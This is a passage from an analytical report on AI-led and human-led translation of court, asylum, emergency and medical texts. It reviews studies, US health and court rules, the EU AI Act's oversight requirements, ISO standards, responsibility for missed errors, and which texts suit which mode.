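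That is a strong result for a model from 2024, but it rests on one judgment and on average scores. If a translation swapped the appellant and the respondent in a single paragraph and every rater cut that paragraph's score from 10 to 0, the average would fall by only 0.05. Smaller errors are even easier to miss in an average. The English judgment refers to "anti-China forces", but the agent team's Chinese translation says "some" such forces, which the annotations mark as a change of meaning. In a law or a charge, that word could change who is covered.

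No person corrected any of these translations. One agent has the title "Senior Legal Reviser" in the system's instructions, but all four reviewers are software, so the experiment did not test how well a human would have reviewed the drafts. Xuan and Kit estimate that this judgment would cost about $464 with human editing at 4 cents a word, compared with $1,390 for a human translation at 12 cents a word. At those rates, an editor would have to work through three times as many words an hour as a translator to earn the same, a wider gap than among Belgian freelancers.

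An earlier comparison of legal translations also gives reason for caution about automatic scores. In *Large Language Models "ad referendum"*, Briva-Iglesias, Cavalheiro Camargo and Dogru (2024) found that automatic metrics generally favoured Google Translate over language models, but human evaluators rated the language models, especially GPT-4, as comparable or slightly better.

### Official documents and asylum claims

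*Machine translation for language access in government settings* (Rodríguez and Jiménez-Crespo, 2026) reports an experiment that included human review. Twenty-seven professional translators worked on government legal documents in English and Spanish. They translated from scratch, post-edited machine drafts and evaluated quality with an adapted form of MQM, while software logged their keystrokes. Post-editing was significantly faster than translating from scratch, and overall quality was similar. GPT-4's raw drafts scored higher than those of DeepL and Google Translate.

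This agrees with Brewster and colleagues' finding that reviewed drafts of Spanish discharge instructions were at least as good as professional translations. It is the best available support for AI-led work on official texts, but only for overall quality in a language that models translate well.

Much less is known about what happens when staff use such tools on their own. Wang (2025), in *A Survey-Based Analysis About Consequential Risk of Errors and Ethical Complexities*, examined machine translation in government legal and health services. Despite the title, Wang surveyed news reports found through Google, not people. Three of the reports concern asylum:

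- In 2019 the BBC reported that a manual for US immigration staff called pasting text into tools such as Google Translate "the most efficient approach" when vetting refugees. Individual officers decided whether to ask for a human translator.
- In February 2023 *The Guardian* reported that the UK Home Office required some refugees to answer more than 50 questions in English within 20 working days. It suggested online translation tools for those who had difficulty.
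- In September 2023 *The Guardian* reported errors in an app that the United States required asylum seekers to use. Part of its Haitian Creole help section appeared largely as strings of letters without spaces or the necessary accents.

In the first two cases, the person best placed to request a check could not tell that the translation needed one. The US officer presumably used Google Translate because they could not read the original, and the refugee could not read the English that went to the Home Office. These policies may have changed since.

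Wang concludes that general users are unaware of the risks, but news reports can't show what most users know. They also can't show how often translations fail, because journalists write about the ones that do. Wang also concludes, from two Google searches in March 2024 and May 2025, that guidelines on responsible use were largely missing. However, Spulak cites 2011 guidance from the US Department of Justice that strongly discouraged unreviewed machine translation, even with a disclaimer. Staff may not have known about this guidance.

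A survey of 2,520 professionals in UK public services provides better evidence on that point (Vieira, 2024, *Uses of AI Translation in Public Services*). Wang reports that at least 33% had used machine translation at work, and over half of those users said they did so on personal devices. Machine translation had never come up in workplace training for 72% of respondents. If an employee pastes a letter into a translation website on a private phone, the employer doesn't know about it and so can't arrange a review.

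### Text messages to 911

Emergency services have the least time for review. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, studied a US city's new service for texting the emergency number 911 in 55 languages. Their paper describes two visits to the call centre, including a test in September 2025 in which a native Arabic speaker and a native Nepali speaker used phrases from real text messages. It gives no accuracy figures because it is a case study rather than a benchmark.

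Both testers had difficulties. The system was meant to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, but people usually text in their regional dialects. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, while most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters, and the Nepali tester was not sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. Someone reporting an emergency would face these problems before translation quality became an issue.

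No human translator checks the messages, either as they arrive or afterwards. The dispatcher sees the original and the English translation but usually can't read the original. The sender may know enough English to notice a mistake, but doesn't see the translation or which language the software detected. The service also doesn't tell the sender that a machine is translating. Court and colleagues recommend showing the translations to both sides. The sender could then check them, although nobody has tested whether this would delay help.

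The supplier's representative said that the service aimed to shorten response times for people with limited English, but nobody was measuring whether it did. The supplier had also given the call centre no evaluation data. The centre already has telephone interpreters, who helped with about 4,000 of its 670,000 calls in 2024. Its staff prefer voice calls because they can also hear distress and background noise. Text translation may still help someone who can't safely speak. A translator could prepare and check the dispatcher's standard questions in advance, so the software would translate only the caller's replies.

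### What courts tell their staff

US guidance now largely allows AI-led translation of documents if a qualified person reviews the result. Spulak wrote her guide for the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which advises courts across the country. It separates uses by what a mistake could do:

| Use | Advice |
|---|---|
| Speech in the courtroom | Never use machine translation |
| Court forms, instructions and transcripts | Use it only for drafts, which a professional legal translator must review |
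| Brief questions, such as the way to the toilets | Acceptable |
| Where to file papers or find a particular courtroom | Take care, because a wrong answer could have legal consequences |

The guide also tells courts to keep a record of the software's input and output, which the Kansas court lacked. It recommends a complaints procedure and a clear notice that a machine produced the text. Even simple words need checking. In one pilot that NCSC staff observed, the software repeatedly translated "court" as a sports court. This confused the public, and court staff did not understand the problem because they could not read the language.

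More recent federal documents are similar. CRLA's *Language Access in California Courts* (2026), a letter from legal aid advocates, cites a December 2025 federal purchasing guide that rules out machine translation without qualified human review. It also cites a May 2026 report in which the US Commission on Civil Rights called for human reviewers whenever an agency uses machine translation or AI. The Commission wanted stakeholders or a qualified proofreader to check that the text is accurate and neither too colloquial nor too formal.

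For uses with moderate or high risk, the AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts requires a "human-in-the-loop", meaning a person who actively monitors the output and can revise it before use. It describes the AI as "only" an assistive tool. This wording blurs the distinction between AI-led and human-led translation, because a model that writes the whole draft does more than assist. California Courts' *Executing a Translation Project* is more practical. It tells a court to check a finished translation for legal accuracy first, and then to have a near-native speaker check that the formatted version still reads well.

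Courts have not always followed the guidance. When NCSC surveyed managers of state language programmes, only one of the 11 who replied reported any use of machine translation, and that was for live captions in English. Yet CRLA reports that at least 32 county courts in California used an app that translates speech into text at counters and self-help centres, at various times between about 2020 and 2026. The app's output included "Sting the judge to reduce a fever", and it confused DUI (driving under the influence) with IUD (a contraceptive device). CRLA is campaigning against such tools, and it gives examples but no error rate. Even so, the contrast suggests that state-level surveys can miss what local courts do.

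Cost and staff shortages push courts towards more automation. Murphy (2026) reports in *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money* that Ireland's Courts Service, which spends about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting, was considering AI translators in July 2026.

### Orange County's translator

In *Court Application for Translation (CAT)*, Sanchez and Howard (2025), both senior officials of the Superior Court in Orange County, California, describe a language-model system that the court set up for Spanish and Vietnamese. It uses legal glossaries and the court's own translated forms. In a blind test, a certified translator gave the system's Spanish an average of 3.75 out of 5, compared with 2.80 for Microsoft's Azure translator.

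However, the scale measured how natural the text sounded, from "Incoherent" to "Fluent and Natural", not whether it was accurate. The court also had a language model compare 400 translations with official ones, in a test that included meaning. The translations averaged 3.85, where 3 meant generally equivalent and 4 meant very close to the official version.

The court began with brochures and video scripts, then moved to reports in juvenile dependency cases, in which a judge decides whether a child can safely stay with the parents. These reports are often more than 75 pages long, and interpreters had spent hours translating them aloud. The court planned to start with one type of report in one courtroom in mid-September 2025, but a shortage of interpreters led it to introduce the system for all reports in all dependency courtrooms on 21 August.

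NCSC's *Navigating AI in court translation* advises courts to start small and says that Orange County hired certified translators and interpreters for quality control. The State Justice Institute, which also promotes the project, describes it as machine translation combined with certified human review. Neither makes clear whether a translator compares every report with the original or only checks samples. This matters to the parents in a particular case, because their report may go unchecked if translators only check samples.

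Full review would take a long time. At 250 words a page, a 75-page report has nearly 19,000 words. Reviewers in the study by Brewster and colleagues needed about 95 minutes per 1,000 words, so one report would take them about 30 hours. Their texts were very short, and reviewing a long one would probably go much faster, but even at ten times the speed it would take three hours. A court that uses the software because it has too few interpreters may struggle to find that time.

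### A human check that missed an error

In a British asylum appeal, an obvious error remained in a machine translation after someone had compared it with the original. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) describes the decision, which the immigration tribunal issued on 5 October 2026. A witness had written a letter supporting the appellant's claim that he belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood in Egypt. The witness first told the judge that his daughter had translated it into English.

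The judge then noticed that the letter ended with a chatbot's offer to its user to adapt it into a formal affidavit or use more neutral wording. When asked about this, the witness explained that he had written the letter in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it and asked his daughter to check that the two versions meant the same. The appellant's solicitors had then filed the letter without removing the offer. The judge called it "unfortunate" that the tribunal had to notice this, but nobody argued that the use of AI made the evidence less reliable.

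The daughter may have checked only the sentences that had an Arabic counterpart, or her father may have copied the final version from the chatbot after she had finished. Either way, two sets of people had a chance to remove the sentence. The solicitors could have seen that it did not belong there without knowing Arabic, as the judge did. If the translation had dropped a "not" from the witness's account, only the daughter's comparison with the Arabic could have revealed it.

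## Who is responsible for the translation

In the Egyptian asylum appeal, the witness decided to use ChatGPT, his daughter compared its English with his Arabic, and the solicitors filed the letter. If a missing "not" had damaged the appellant's case, each of them could have blamed someone else. Being responsible for a translation can mean answering for its wording, for checking it, or for the decision to use a model. It can also mean answering to the person harmed by an error.

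| Responsibility | AI-led mode | Human-led mode |
|---|---|---|
| For the wording | No person wrote it, so whoever approves it takes it over | The translator, including any suggestion they accepted |
| For the check | The reviewer, often the only person who compares the two texts | The translator, then a reviser if there is one |
| For the decision to use a model | The organisation, or an employee acting alone | The organisation for allowing it, the translator for each use |
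| Towards the person harmed | The organisation that issued the text, and possibly the reviewer or a supplier | The organisation that issued the text, and possibly the translator or a supplier |

Whether AI or a human led the translation makes little difference to a patient who takes ibuprofen with warfarin because of a mistranslated sheet. The patient dealt with the hospital and probably doesn't know how it translated the sheet. The hospital may be able to recover its losses from an agency, a freelancer or a software company, depending on the contracts. The model cannot lose a licence or pay damages, and developers' terms of use commonly leave users to check the output.

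Often nobody formally decides to use a model. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* cites a survey in which 57% of US physicians used AI translation or planned to adopt it within a year. A physician who pastes a discharge sheet into a chatbot makes that decision for the hospital, possibly without its knowledge.

### Blame for missed errors

After an accident in the AI-led mode, the reviewer is easy to blame because their name is on the approved sheet. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this position. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for failures they had little control over.

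In many legal systems, professionals are negligent only if their work falls below what a reasonably competent colleague would have done. By that standard, overlooking a dropped "No" may not be negligent. In the experiment by Sarti and colleagues, three of the six professionals who worked without highlights failed to restore a missing negation, though they were experienced and had the source text in front of them. A court might still see the error as obvious, because errors look obvious once someone has pointed them out.

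The manager who designed the process is in a different position from the reviewers. In the earlier leaflet example, 15 bad leaflets in 1,000 reached patients after plain review. The hospital, not the reviewers, accepted that rate, knowingly or not, when it adopted the model, set the deadlines and decided that one check was enough. If it pays by the word, it has also given reviewers a reason to read quickly. It seems fair to hold reviewers responsible for how carefully they worked, and the hospital for the errors that careful reviewers predictably miss.

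This doesn't excuse a reviewer who approves a text without opening the source, or who accepts a job they know they can't do in the time allowed. Reviewers can protect themselves and the patient by stating what they did. "I compared the 12 marked sentences with the English" is more useful than "reviewed", because the hospital then knows nobody has compared the rest.

Translators in the human-led mode have less excuse for errors than post-editors do, because they read the source before writing and could have rejected the model's suggestion. But if the client makes them start from a full machine draft, they deserve to be judged as post-editors.

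### The US health rule

US health law contains the most specific legal duty to review machine translation. Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes, including on the basis of national origin. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies the ban to language. Youdelman and de Kervor (2025), in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557*, explain that it covers almost every organisation in the health system, including hospitals, clinics, insurers and state agencies.

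The relevant part of the rule, 45 CFR 92.201, appears in the online federal code as eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*. An organisation that uses machine translation must have a qualified human translator review the result in any of three situations:

- The text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
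- The source contains "complex, non-literal or technical language".

A discharge sheet with a warfarin dose meets all three conditions, though one would be enough, while directions to the hospital car park probably meet none. Nguyen (2026), a lawyer who advises health companies, concludes in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* that many healthcare documents probably meet at least one condition, so AI translation without human review might break the rule.

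The reviewer also has to be qualified. *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*, a letter to health organisations from the HHS Office for Civil Rights (2024), defines a qualified translator as someone who has demonstrated proficiency in writing and understanding both languages. The translator must also be able to translate accurately and impartially, using any specialised vocabulary, and must follow professional ethics, including confidentiality. Employees who only say they are fluent have not shown that they qualify. A bilingual nurse who skims a Spanish sheet between patients may therefore not count as a reviewer, and a physician who reads only a back-translation does not.

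The rule does not define "reviewed". It sets no minimum time, requires no record of the review, and does not explicitly require the reviewer to read the source. According to the letter, the review is meant to ensure accuracy, which is hard to do without comparing the two texts. But a hospital could argue that light post-editing or a check of marked sentences was enough. Under the eCFR text, when HHS judges whether a hospital has provided meaningful access, it must give substantial weight to the importance of the particular communication and consider how effective the hospital's written language procedures are. A hospital that defines review in those procedures is therefore in a better position than one that leaves the definition to each ward.

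In the human-led mode, the hospital must use a qualified translator, but the rule does not require a second person to check the work, although professionals made clinically significant errors in 7% to 20% of the sections that Martos and colleagues examined. The general duty to provide accurate language services still applies to those errors. A translator who lets a model fill in a standard paragraph and compares it with the English would presumably satisfy the review requirement too.

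### Urgent cases and translations without review

Nguyen reports that someone asked HHS during the public consultation to require human review of every machine translation, and that HHS declined. HHS also declined to require hospitals to tell patients when they use machine translation.

In its December 2024 letter, the HHS Office for Civil Rights advises hospitals to warn patients that translations not requiring review may contain errors. The office says the letter does not bind the public, so this advice is weaker than a legal duty to notify. A warning is also of limited use to patients who can't read the original, although it may prompt them to ask for an interpreter.

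The letter also allows for emergencies in which there may be no time for review. In its example, an emergency medical technician has to treat someone urgently and no other language help is available. It may then be reasonable to use machine translation while a colleague looks for a qualified interpreter. A qualified human translator must check the machine translation "as soon as practicable".

This exception fits a roadside emergency better than a routine discharge at 2 a.m., where the hospital could have predicted needing a Spanish sheet. A later check helps only if someone acts on it. If a translator finds the missing "No" the next morning, the hospital has to reach the patient before the next dose of ibuprofen, so it should record who received each unreviewed sheet and how to contact them.

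Some states have added their own rules. Nguyen describes a Texas law that requires disclosure when AI is used in health services or treatment, and a California law that requires a disclaimer on AI communications that no human has reviewed. As of May 2026, the California Senate was considering AB 1242, a bill that would exclude AI without human review from the legal definition of a qualified translator.

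### Changes in 2026

The review requirement was still in force on 20 July 2026, with the same three conditions. In October 2025, a federal court struck down only the part of the 2024 rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS confirmed in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against national-origin discrimination.

HHS has put a new Section 1557 proposal on its agenda. According to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Trump Administration Releases the Long Overdue 2026 Unified Agenda*, HHS had not yet published the text, which will probably concern sex discrimination. The proposal might not affect language services, but that will be unclear until HHS publishes it.

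Other federal protections for people with limited English have weakened. On 14 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security withdrew its 2011 guidance on language access for organisations it funds, as AILA's *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026) records. Later that month, HHS changed its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The regulations no longer cover practices that are discriminatory in effect but not in intent, although HHS can still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent.

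The change matters because hospitals rarely mistranslate on purpose. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains that a 2001 Supreme Court decision already prevented individuals from suing over discriminatory effects under Title VI, so without HHS enforcement they are "effectively without recourse" under that law. The change applies only to Title VI. The duty to review machine translation is in the separate Section 1557 rule, and its wording does not depend on whether the hospital meant to discriminate.

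An agency can withdraw guidance with a notice, but HHS would have to amend the Section 1557 rule to remove the duty. The need for an amendment may offer less protection than it seems, since HHS issued the Title VI change without first asking for public comment.

A patient harmed by a bad translation can complain to the HHS Office for Civil Rights and, in some circumstances, sue. An investigation can make a hospital change its procedures, but patients who want compensation may have to bring an ordinary malpractice claim. Youdelman and de Kervor cite a study commissioned by the National Health Law Program that identified 35 malpractice and negligence cases involving failures to provide language services. These cases show that a hospital can face such claims, but not how a court would divide responsibility among a hospital, its reviewer and the supplier of a language model.

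### The objection from rare languages

*Multi-Method Validation* objects that the federal rule requiring a qualified translator does little for patients when none is available. If a hospital can't find a Haitian Creole translator to review a machine translation before the patient leaves, it may hand over the English sheet, leaving the patient with no translation. The paper raises the possibility that performance standards for the software might balance quality and access better for standardised patient education materials.

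The paper's data are too weak to justify relaxing human review of critical documents, as the paper itself concludes. Its similarity scores may miss an invented dose or a reversal of "take" and "do not take", and it tested only patient education materials, not consent forms or clinical notes. Yet it presents the same scores as empirical support for using a model's translation in emergencies before a human has reviewed it. The scores are poor evidence for that too, because they may miss a reversed instruction.

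Review is also hardest to arrange in some of the languages that need it most, such as Somali. Martos and colleagues found harmful errors in nearly every section machine-translated into Somali. Current models are probably much better, but a hospital can't confirm this without people who read Somali.

The objection is still right that a hospital can't protect patients simply by withholding translations. The federal rule requires language services to be "accurate and timely", so even a perfect sheet falls short if it arrives a week after discharge. A hospital with no Somali translator on site could have a qualified interpreter explain the English sheet by telephone, then send a reviewed written translation later. It could also have a translator prepare the most common warnings in advance. These measures cost money, and some small hospitals may not be able to arrange them for every language.

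### What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

The US rule requires a qualified person to review a translation, depending on the text. The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, bases its requirements on what an AI system is for. If the use is high-risk, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively.

Article 14 lists what the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

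- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A manager who can't read Arabic could hardly meet these requirements when overseeing translation into Arabic, since they could neither spot an unexpected result nor interpret the output. A reviewer who can read both texts but can't stop the translation's release would lack the necessary authority.

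The Act's reference to automation bias is unusual in legislation and addresses a real problem. But awareness of the bias may not be enough to help overseers catch more errors, since most translators in the highlighting experiments misjudged how the software affected their work. The Act does not require organisations to measure how many errors their overseers miss.

### When translation is high-risk

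A system can be high-risk under the Act for either of two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an independent assessment under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, essential services, law enforcement, asylum and the administration of justice. Some vendors wrongly claim on their web pages that the Act treats all translation tools as high-risk.

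Annex III does not list translation. In healthcare, it covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for services, and systems that sort emergency calls or patients by urgency. A tool that only translates discharge sheets does neither, and it probably isn't a medical device. Article 14 therefore probably does not apply to the warfarin sheet, even though a mistake in it could kill someone.

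Translation in an asylum office can come closer to a listed use. Annex III lists systems that help authorities examine asylum applications and assess the reliability of evidence. But under Article 6, a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A system can qualify for this exception by performing only a preparatory task for the assessment. Recital 53, part of the explanatory text before the articles, gives "AI systems used for translation of initial documents" as an example.

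According to the same recital, the exception covers preparatory tasks because they have very little impact on the assessment that follows. This reasoning fits a rough translation that helps an official sort papers, but not one that the official relies on to decide whether an applicant is telling the truth. There is a good argument that a system used for the second purpose should count as high-risk despite the example in the recital. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning. The exception is never available for a system that profiles people.

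The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Someone in the EU who is injured by a mistranslation may also have a claim against the software company. The 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. It is unclear whether one wrong sentence would make a translation tool defective, particularly if the company had warned users to check the output.

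### The ISO standards

Translation companies often follow ISO standards because clients ask for them, not because the law requires them. The 2015 edition of ISO 17100 covers human translation and excludes post-edited machine output, so human-led work can meet it. AI-led work falls under ISO 18587, the post-editing standard.

The two standards require similar qualifications. Under ISO 17100, a translator needs either a degree in translation, a degree in another subject plus two years of full-time experience, or five years of full-time experience. Under the 2017 edition of ISO 18587, post-editors can qualify in much the same ways, but they are also expected to know how machine translation works and what errors it typically makes. Their tasks include making sure that the translation adds and omits nothing, so a post-editor who leaves out the "No" from the ibuprofen warning has not met the standard,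 even if the sentence reads well.

The standards differ more in the checks they require. ISO 17100 requires translators to check their own work and a second person to revise it against the source. The reviser needs a translator's skills and experience in the subject. An extra reading by a subject expert, such as a physician, is optional. The 2017 edition of ISO 18587 does not require revision, though the 2026 draft adds a clause on it.

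Companies that follow the current standards can therefore check a human translation against the source twice and a machine translation only once, which is hard to justify for a discharge sheet. Because the standards differ, a purchaser who asks for "ISO-certified translation" should name the standard. A translation by one linguist working alone does not meet ISO 17100, however good it is.

Language models make it harder to tell which of the two standards applies to a job. ISO 17100 is the wrong one if the translator accepts most of the sentences from the model, but the 2015 edition doesn't define how many suggestions a translator can accept before the work becomes post-editing. A client who cares about the difference has to set a limit in the contract.

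### Certified translations and professional codes

A certified translation comes with a signed statement by someone who vouches for it. Under US immigration regulations, the translator must certify that an English translation is complete and accurate, and that they are competent to translate from the original language. In Spain, sworn translators authorised by the foreign ministry sign and stamp translations for official use.

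The certificate makes a named person responsible for the wording. It does not certify that the original document is true, that a second person revised the translation or that the translator worked without a model. It also does not imply that the translator has passed an exam. The American Translators Association (ATA), which runs such an exam, distinguishes a certified translator, who has passed it, from a certified translation, which a translator without that credential can also provide.

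A post-editor can honestly certify that a translation is accurate and complete only after comparing every sentence with the source, rather than just reading the translation. The US immigration rule refers only to "the translator", so it is somewhat unclear who should sign an AI-led translation. The safest choice is the person who compared the whole text with the original.

Professional codes place heavy responsibility on the individual translator. The Translator's Charter of the International Federation of Translators, which dates from 1963, states that a translation is always made "on the sole responsibility of the translator", whatever the contract. ATA's code of ethics commits members to convey meaning faithfully and accurately, to represent their qualifications and responsibilities honestly, and to work within their capabilities. This can naturally be read to mean that members should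 not present lightly edited machine output as their own translation or take on a medical review without knowing the terminology.

The Charter's principle suits a translator who controls the work from start to finish, but it is harder to apply to a post-editor when the client has chosen the model, written the prompt and set the deadline. Giving the post-editor sole responsibility leaves the people who made those choices with none. The principle is still useful in practice because it gives translators a professional reason to refuse a job they can't do properly.

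### Records of a review

After an accident, the hospital may have to prove that someone reviewed the translation. A tick in a box next to "human review" proves only that someone ticked it. Better records answer particular questions:

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The source text, the model's draft and the released version | Did the model, the reviewer or someone later introduce the error? |
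| The model and its version, the prompt and the glossary | Could the same error be in other documents? |
| The reviewer's name, languages and qualifications | Was the reviewer qualified? |
| The instructions and the time allowed | Did the reviewer have a fair chance to find the error? |
| The time spent, and whether the source was open | Did the reviewer compare the texts? |
| The reviewer's changes and their responses to alerts | What did the reviewer notice? |
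| The name of the person who released the text, and the time | Did the release follow the review? |

The reviewer's instructions and time limit are easy to leave out of the record because they concern the manager rather than the reviewer. Without them, an investigator can see that the reviewer spent four minutes on a translated sheet, but not that the hospital had allowed only three.

When a reviewer makes no changes, the draft may have needed none, or the reviewer may not have read it. A record of how long the reviewer had both texts open is some evidence that they compared them, though they may have been doing something else. Tests with planted errors can show how well a hospital's reviewers work in general, but not whether a reviewer properly checked a particular sheet.

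The EU Act requires organisations to keep the automatic logs they control from a high-risk system for at least six months. For other translations, the period depends on other laws and the organisation's policy. A hospital would be wise to keep its review records for as long as a patient could bring a claim, which is usually years. In the United States, health organisations with at least 15 employees must appoint a coordinator for Section 1557. Youdelman and de Kervor list handling complaints and coordinating the required records among the coordinator's duties, so this person is well placed to oversee review records.

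### Monitoring the whole organisation

Someone has to examine the records of individual reviews together to see a pattern. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, propose that hospitals monitor what a model does across all its uses rather than each use separately. Suppose that each month a model drops one negation in discharge sheets, one in appointment letters and one in messages to patients. Each department would see an isolated mistake, but someone who looked at all three would see a fault in the model's translation. The hospital would also have to separate the results by language, because good results in Spanish could hide bad ones in Somali.

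Under the proposal, software would screen large numbers of outputs and people would examine the cases it flags. This costs much less than full review but has the same weakness as other selective review. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need human oversight and monitoring of the specific task. They have not tested whether their framework prevents harm.

Their recommendations for managers fill a gap in the legal rules. They want hospitals to name the person who must find the cause when performance declines, since detecting a problem does not fix it. They also note that employees may use models without reporting it, and suggest recognising and rewarding people who bring such uses into the official system, since punishing them might only encourage concealment.

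Hospitals may also find it hard to switch off a faulty model if their staff depend on it. Kellogg and colleagues therefore recommend that professionals regularly practise high-impact tasks without AI. A hospital's translators could, for example, translate some discharge sheets from scratch each month, so that they would still be able to take over if the hospital had to withdraw the model.

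## Which texts suit which mode

When a hospital's translators can work in either mode, the hospital should choose AI-led work for a given kind of text only if it saves time and leaves at most as many dangerous errors in the finished text as when a translator writes the draft.

### The time condition

Review saves time only if

time to read and compare the draft + time to fix its errors < time to translate afresh.

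In the study by Brewster and colleagues, review took 7.1 minutes per text on average, 58% less than the 16.8 minutes for translation. In Armenian, review took 11.2 minutes, only 14% less than the 13.0 minutes for translation.

The linguists did not time reading and fixing separately, but Arabic reviewers needed only 3.5 minutes for the whole job, which puts a rough upper limit on reading time. If reading took 3.5 minutes in every language, fixing took 3.6 minutes on average and 7.7 in Armenian. Under that assumption, review would have stopped saving time if the drafts had needed almost four times as much fixing on average, or only about a quarter more in Armenian.

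These figures compare review with conventional translation. A translator in the human-led mode may be faster because the software supplies repeated passages. In the Belgian guideline experiment, a translation memory cut the time for updated documents by 28%. The same cut would reduce the average translation time to about 12 minutes, still well above the 7.1 minutes for review. For Armenian, however, it would reduce translation time to 9.4 minutes, less than the 11.2 minutes for review. The experiment found no such saving for new guidelines, so this calculation only illustrates how easily review's advantage can disappear when it is narrow.

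The result also depends on how thoroughly the reviewer works. *Utilization of Generative AI in Medical Translation* (2025), by the Japanese translation company Human Science, reports that when people corrected full ChatGPT drafts of medical texts, removing every error could take longer than translating normally. The company gives no figures and sells both translation and AI tools, but the point is plausible because the last few errors are the slowest to find, and a reviewer who skips them will appear efficient.

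### The safety condition

AI-led work is safer only if fewer dangerous errors remain in the model's draft after review than in a translator's own text after checking. The remaining errors include any that the reviewer adds, as in the residual-error formula. For a fair comparison, both texts should get the same number of checks.

Suppose a translator's checked work leaves a critical error in 10 of every 1,000 sheets. The table shows how AI-led work would compare in four invented situations if reviewers added no errors. The catch rates are close to those of unaided professionals in the experiments with planted errors.

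| Situation | Bad drafts per 1,000 | Share that reviewers fix | Bad sheets after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25 | 60% | 10 |
| Better model | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| Weaker reviewer | 25 | 44% | 14 |
| Rarer language | 100 | 60% | 40 |

A better model helps with both conditions, because its drafts contain fewer errors for the reviewer to fix or miss. Kim and Kim cite several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which machine translations of single sentences approached or surpassed the quality of human work. But a better model also checks human drafts better, so the translator's number of bad sheets may fall below 10 as well.

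A weaker reviewer makes AI-led work less safe but can make it look faster, because a reviewer who misses errors spends no time correcting them. Good models and strong reviewers are usually both harder to find for a rarer language, although human translators may also make more mistakes in a language with few medical dictionaries. A hospital that measures only minutes per page would notice the time saved by a better model, but could easily mistake the time saved by a weaker reviewer for an improvement.

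### Five cases

| Text | Suggested mode | What could change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Routine discharge sheet in Spanish | AI-led, with full post-editing | No qualified reviewer, or an unusually dangerous drug |
| The same sheet in Somali | Human-led | Good results from a test of a current model, or too few translators |
| Standard consent form | Human-led, with revision | A passage written for one patient and needed the same day |
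| Mental-health leaflet | Human-led | Evidence that readers find reviewed drafts equally respectful |
| Repetitive regulatory file | Human-led, with stored translations for repeats | A file with little repetition |

**A routine discharge sheet in Spanish** meets the time condition, since review in the hospital study took little more than half as long as translation. Linguists also gave the reviewed versions 4.7 out of 5 for adequacy, against 4.3 for the professional translations. Spanish was the only language in which the raw draft was not the version raters liked least. The study did not report how many critical errors survived review, so calling AI-led work safe enough is a judgement. It seems reasonable if a qualified reviewer checks every sentence against the original and software compares the numbers. A sheet that mentions warfarin is less routine, and having a second reader check the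 lines about medicines would take little extra work.

**The same sheet in Somali** also seems to meet the time condition. Even if review had taken 11.2 minutes, as it did for Armenian, it would have saved almost ten of the 21 minutes that translation took. The choice therefore depends on safety. Raters preferred the professional version in 42.5% of cases and the reviewed one in 38.3%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The linguists gave the reviewed versions lower scores for adequacy and fluency, which is better evidence against them. Choosing the human-led mode is still partly a precaution, because the drafts came from a 2024 model. A hospital could settle the question for its own texts by having Somali translators work in both modes and someone else count the errors.

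**A standard consent form** is different because many patients receive the same text. At the hospital study's speeds, a 2,000-word form would take about seven and a half hours to translate and a little over three to review. If 500 patients use the form, AI-led work saves about half a minute per patient, but a single missed error reaches all 500. Those speeds come from very short texts, so they probably overstate the saving. This arithmetic is a reason to prefer human-led work, but it doesn't measure how safe that work is. The London experiment doesn't settle the question, because its bilingual form was a professional translation. If a doctor adds a paragraph about one patient's risks, that paragraph is more like a discharge sheet, and AI-led work with full review may be the only way to have it ready before the operation.

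**A mental-health leaflet** can harm readers without containing a factual error. A model might translate "a person with schizophrenia" as *un esquizofrénico*, "a schizophrenic". The Spanish is fluent and the illness is correct, but the phrase defines the person by the illness. A post-editor told to make only necessary changes may leave it alone. Researchers have found that machine wording tends to survive post-editing, which matters more here than in a dosage instruction because the harm comes from the wording.

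The evidence on stigmatising language is indirect. Brewster and colleagues asked raters whether each translation kept the connotation of the English, and the reviewed versions did about as well as the professional ones. But the texts were instructions about feeding tubes and fever, which offer few chances to stigmatise anyone. The preference for human-led work here is therefore a judgement, and even a good translator may use stigmatising terms from habit. Whichever mode the hospital chooses, it should give the translator a list of preferred terms and ask people with the condition to read the translation.

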